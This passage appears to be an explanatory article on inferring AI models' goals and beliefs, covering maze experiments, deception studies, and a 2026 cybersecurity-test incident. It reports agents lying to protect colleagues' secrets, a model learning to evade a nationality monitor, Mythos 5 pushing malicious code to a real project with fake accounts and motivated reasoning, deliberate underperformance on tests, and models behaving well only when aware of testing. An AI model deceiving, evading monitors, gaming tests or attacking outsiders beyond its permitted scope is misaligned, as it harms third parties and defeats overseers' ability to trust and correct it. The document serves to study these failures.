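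Keys distracted the model more. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key. In another maze, two routes to the goal were equally short, but one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% of runs without it.

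The model may have a slight desire for keys, or it may have believed that the key could turn out to be useful, since the prompt explained what keys and doors do. Both explanations predict the same moves in these mazes. A prompt stating that the key does nothing could help distinguish them, because a model that wanted keys for their own sake would still go after the key.

The researchers also trained *probes*, small programs that extract information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered plans several moves long and a rough map showing the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, its activity contained more of the map and longer plans. Afterwards, it mainly contained information about the next move. Such probes can help separate beliefs from goals. If a model heads for the wrong square and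 its internal map places the goal there, it has a false belief about the goal's location.

Another way to interpret failure is to test a model's abilities separately. The same paper reports that Everitt and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure of goal-directedness that accounts for what a model can do. They found that goal-directedness differs measurably from performance in language models and generalises across tasks. Suppose a model finds a key 90% of the time and gets from the key to the goal 90% of the time when each task is tested alone. It should manage both in about 81% of runs. If it manages both in only 50%, lack of ability doesn't explain the difference.

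This comparison assumes that the model tries its best on the separate tasks. A model that deliberately did badly on them would seem less able than it is, and its failures on the whole task would then look like inability.

### When is a false statement deception?

Strategic deception means systematically trying to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. Calling a model's act deceptive in this sense therefore requires claims about what the model believes and wants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that establishing such claims is difficult at best, and that for current language models there may be no definite answer.

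Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that a flat has no damp, after reading a survey that mentions damp. It may believe the survey and want to let the flat, or it may have misread the survey and want to inform the customer. As with Karla's bets, different pairs of belief and goal can explain the same behaviour. Comparing the statement with the chatbot's other statements doesn't always help. Smith and colleagues found that a prompt can sometimes change what a model appears to believe, so a model that contradicts itself may be honest both times.

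Misleading behaviour also need not involve a plan. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner thinks, or it may be trying to make its owner believe something false, as a poker player does when bluffing. We can test which is more likely by seeing what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical. Smith and colleagues recommend similar experiments on models, in which researchers change what a model believes and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

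Researchers who know what they rewarded may still not know how a model earns the reward. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. They rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it when a monitor caught it mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not flag. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about applicants of some nationalities.

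*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty by defining deception through behaviour, without requiring intent. In its simulated office, four employees let personal AI agents divide up the work. Private messages show that two employees, Alice and Carol, refuse to work with their colleague Bob because he has harassed them, and want this kept secret. One of them must work with him, and the other agents keep asking for reasons. An agent therefore can't do all three of being honest, keeping the secret and getting its employee what she wants.

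Of 140 agents running on seven models with downloadable weights, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Of these, 107 made false claims about scheduling or who suited which task, or falsely presented some other true consideration as their real reason. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Taraz and colleagues judged whether a claim was false by checking it against the messages and calendars the agent had access to, because it is easier to establish what information an agent had than what it believed.

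Goals still matter on this definition, because an agent must act systematically to cause the false belief, but a rough goal is enough. One variant of the experiment tested for such a goal. Alice's agent could accept an optional meeting and use it as an excuse to miss a meeting with Bob. In a control without the wish to avoid Bob, agents treated the invitation as optional and didn't use it as an excuse. If agents merely had a habit of citing calendar clashes, they should have done so in the control too, so the contrast supports the hypothesis that they use the excuse to avoid Bob.

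### Why did Mythos 5 attack a stranger's project?

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well several models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It ran the exercise 122 times, and in ten of those runs an agent acted without permission against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), these 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, and the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled its usual safeguards against hacking.

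In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt did no harm. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, describes the model's conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty. Whether the model was dishonest depends partly on what it believed, and in its reasoning it referred to the people it targeted as "personas". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August AISI's researchers were still unsure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

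At least five explanations fit the original run:

- *Honest mistake*: the model wanted to solve the exercise within the rules and believed the maintainer was simulated.
- *Malice*: it wanted to harm the maintainer.
- *Task first*: it wanted the flag and gave little weight to harming outsiders.
- *Momentum*: it carried on with a plan it had already started.
- *Role-play*: it was playing a hacker in a contest where everyone it met was part of the game.

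Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested these possibilities for the institute by replaying the run. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code, replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the exercise's authorised targets and that an attack would affect real people. They restarted the model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, with another program simulating the internet. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer, using the same summaries.

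With about four or more clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs (counting preparation for an attack as continuing). Under the honest-mistake hypothesis, the model attacked only when it judged the attack harmless. With 16 clarifications it gave that judgement less than half the time, so the chance of 25 attacks in 25 runs would be below 2^−25, or about one in 34 million. The hypothesis therefore has a misfit of more than 25 bits.

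A defender of the hypothesis could reply that being asked about harm prompts the model to reason about it, while working on the task doesn't. The replays give this some support. Across the models that attacked, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about harm. But failing to consider whether a person is real is carelessness, which is different from considering the question and reaching the wrong answer.

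Malice fits poorly for another reason. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. A model that wanted to hurt the maintainer would have had little reason to obey.

The task-first explanation fits better but is incomplete. According to one of the 16 clarifications, this line of attack couldn't lead to the flag. A model that wanted only the flag, and believed the summary, would have tried something else. The longer Mythos 5 continued, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack was useful. Its observations didn't justify this change. When the researchers asked another model to assess those observations, it found evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one.

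Järviniemi and colleagues call this *motivated reasoning*, meaning that the model reached conclusions that would allow it to carry on. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% it cited a date in 2026, though the year really was 2026. All the invalid arguments the researchers observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. Lack of ability doesn't explain them either, because Mythos 5 made more of them than less capable Anthropic models did.

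Motivated reasoning is a problem for anyone inferring goals. In Bellot and colleagues' setup, the observer knows the agent's goal but also needs to know its beliefs to predict its choices. If a goal also distorts the beliefs a model reports, those reports aren't independent evidence about its goals.

Momentum could also explain much of the replay result, because the edited summary still listed steps of the attack among the next things to do. A second experiment makes momentum alone an unlikely explanation. The researchers wrote 100 new scenarios in which the summary described failed attempts at an exercise. Models usually worked up to an attack in stages, starting by investigating an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it didn't.

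| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

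GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but this was mostly because it ran into or predicted practical obstacles. Its score of zero is therefore weak evidence that it had the goal of staying within the limits of the exercise.

The explanation that best fits Mythos 5's behaviour is a strong tendency to complete its assigned task, which also biases its reasoning about whether an action is acceptable. Momentum probably contributed in the original run. Role-play remains possible, because the instructions in both experiments described the model as an expert in a hacking competition. Testing this would require replays with a different role. Järviniemi and colleagues also think the bias came from a tendency to complete tasks, and suggest that training may have rewarded it, but they lacked the information about training to confirm this.

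One weakness of the replays is that they were simulations, so a model that treated the maintainer as simulated was correct, even if its arguments were bad. In only 9% of the replays did Mythos 5 consider whether its tools were returning simulated results, so this suspicion probably doesn't explain its behaviour. The problem is serious for GPT-6 Astra. In 89% of its runs on the new scenarios, it stated in its reasoning that its results were fabricated, so we can't infer how it would treat real people from its 32% figure.

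The newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that researchers were testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. They may want to stay within the rules in general, or only during tests. Järviniemi and colleagues don't think their results can show which. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

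### Evidence that people and animals can't provide

Researchers can restart a model from the same state, which they can't do with a person or a mouse. This lets them distinguish occasional errors from fixed exceptions to a goal, which they could never do from a finished record alone. Suppose we could put the mouse back at junction 7, with the same memories and the same hunger, 25 times. If it avoids cheese at junction 7 as a rule, it will turn away every time. If it makes a mistake one time in ten, it will probably turn away two or three times, and the chance of its turning away all 25 times is 10^−25. This works with chatbots because they usually choose their words partly at random. If the researchers turn that randomness off, every restart gives the same result and they have to change the input instead.

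Changing the input is the best way to test for a switch of goals. We don't have to wait for the mouse to reach junction 21 if we can convince it that it is already there. Researchers can change the date in a chatbot's prompt to test whether it has the goal of helping people only until the end of the year. These tests cover only the boundaries that somebody thought to check, and they work only if the model takes the altered input to be real. They are therefore least useful for detecting the goal of behaving well only during tests, because a model with that goal will behave well if it recognises the altered input as a test.

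Training records can reveal exceptions that someone built in, such as a trigger word that makes a model malicious. They can also give an observer a reason to doubt that a model's goals change on a particular date, besides the extra length of that hypothesis. If nothing in training treated the date differently, the change would have no obvious cause. The hypothesis that a model aims to behave well only during tests is harder to dismiss this way, because training can reward only behaviour that the training process observes.

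Researchers can also use records of past runs to check how common a behaviour is. After four other incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe. A search on this scale reduces the risk of basing a theory of a model's goals on one striking conversation.

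Inspecting a model's internal states can provide evidence against attributing goals to it that depend on information it doesn't have. For example, if nothing inside a chatbot registers the date, it can't change its goal at the end of the year. However, a probe may fail to find information that is there.

Examining a model's internal states may be the best way to test whether it behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that internal evidence linked awareness of being tested to a particular choice in 43% of test conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% with Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no indication of how, or how much, that awareness changed the models' behaviour. Researchers could suppress the internal signs of awareness and restart the model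 from the same points. If it then broke rules it had kept before, that would be evidence that it had followed them only because it recognised the test.
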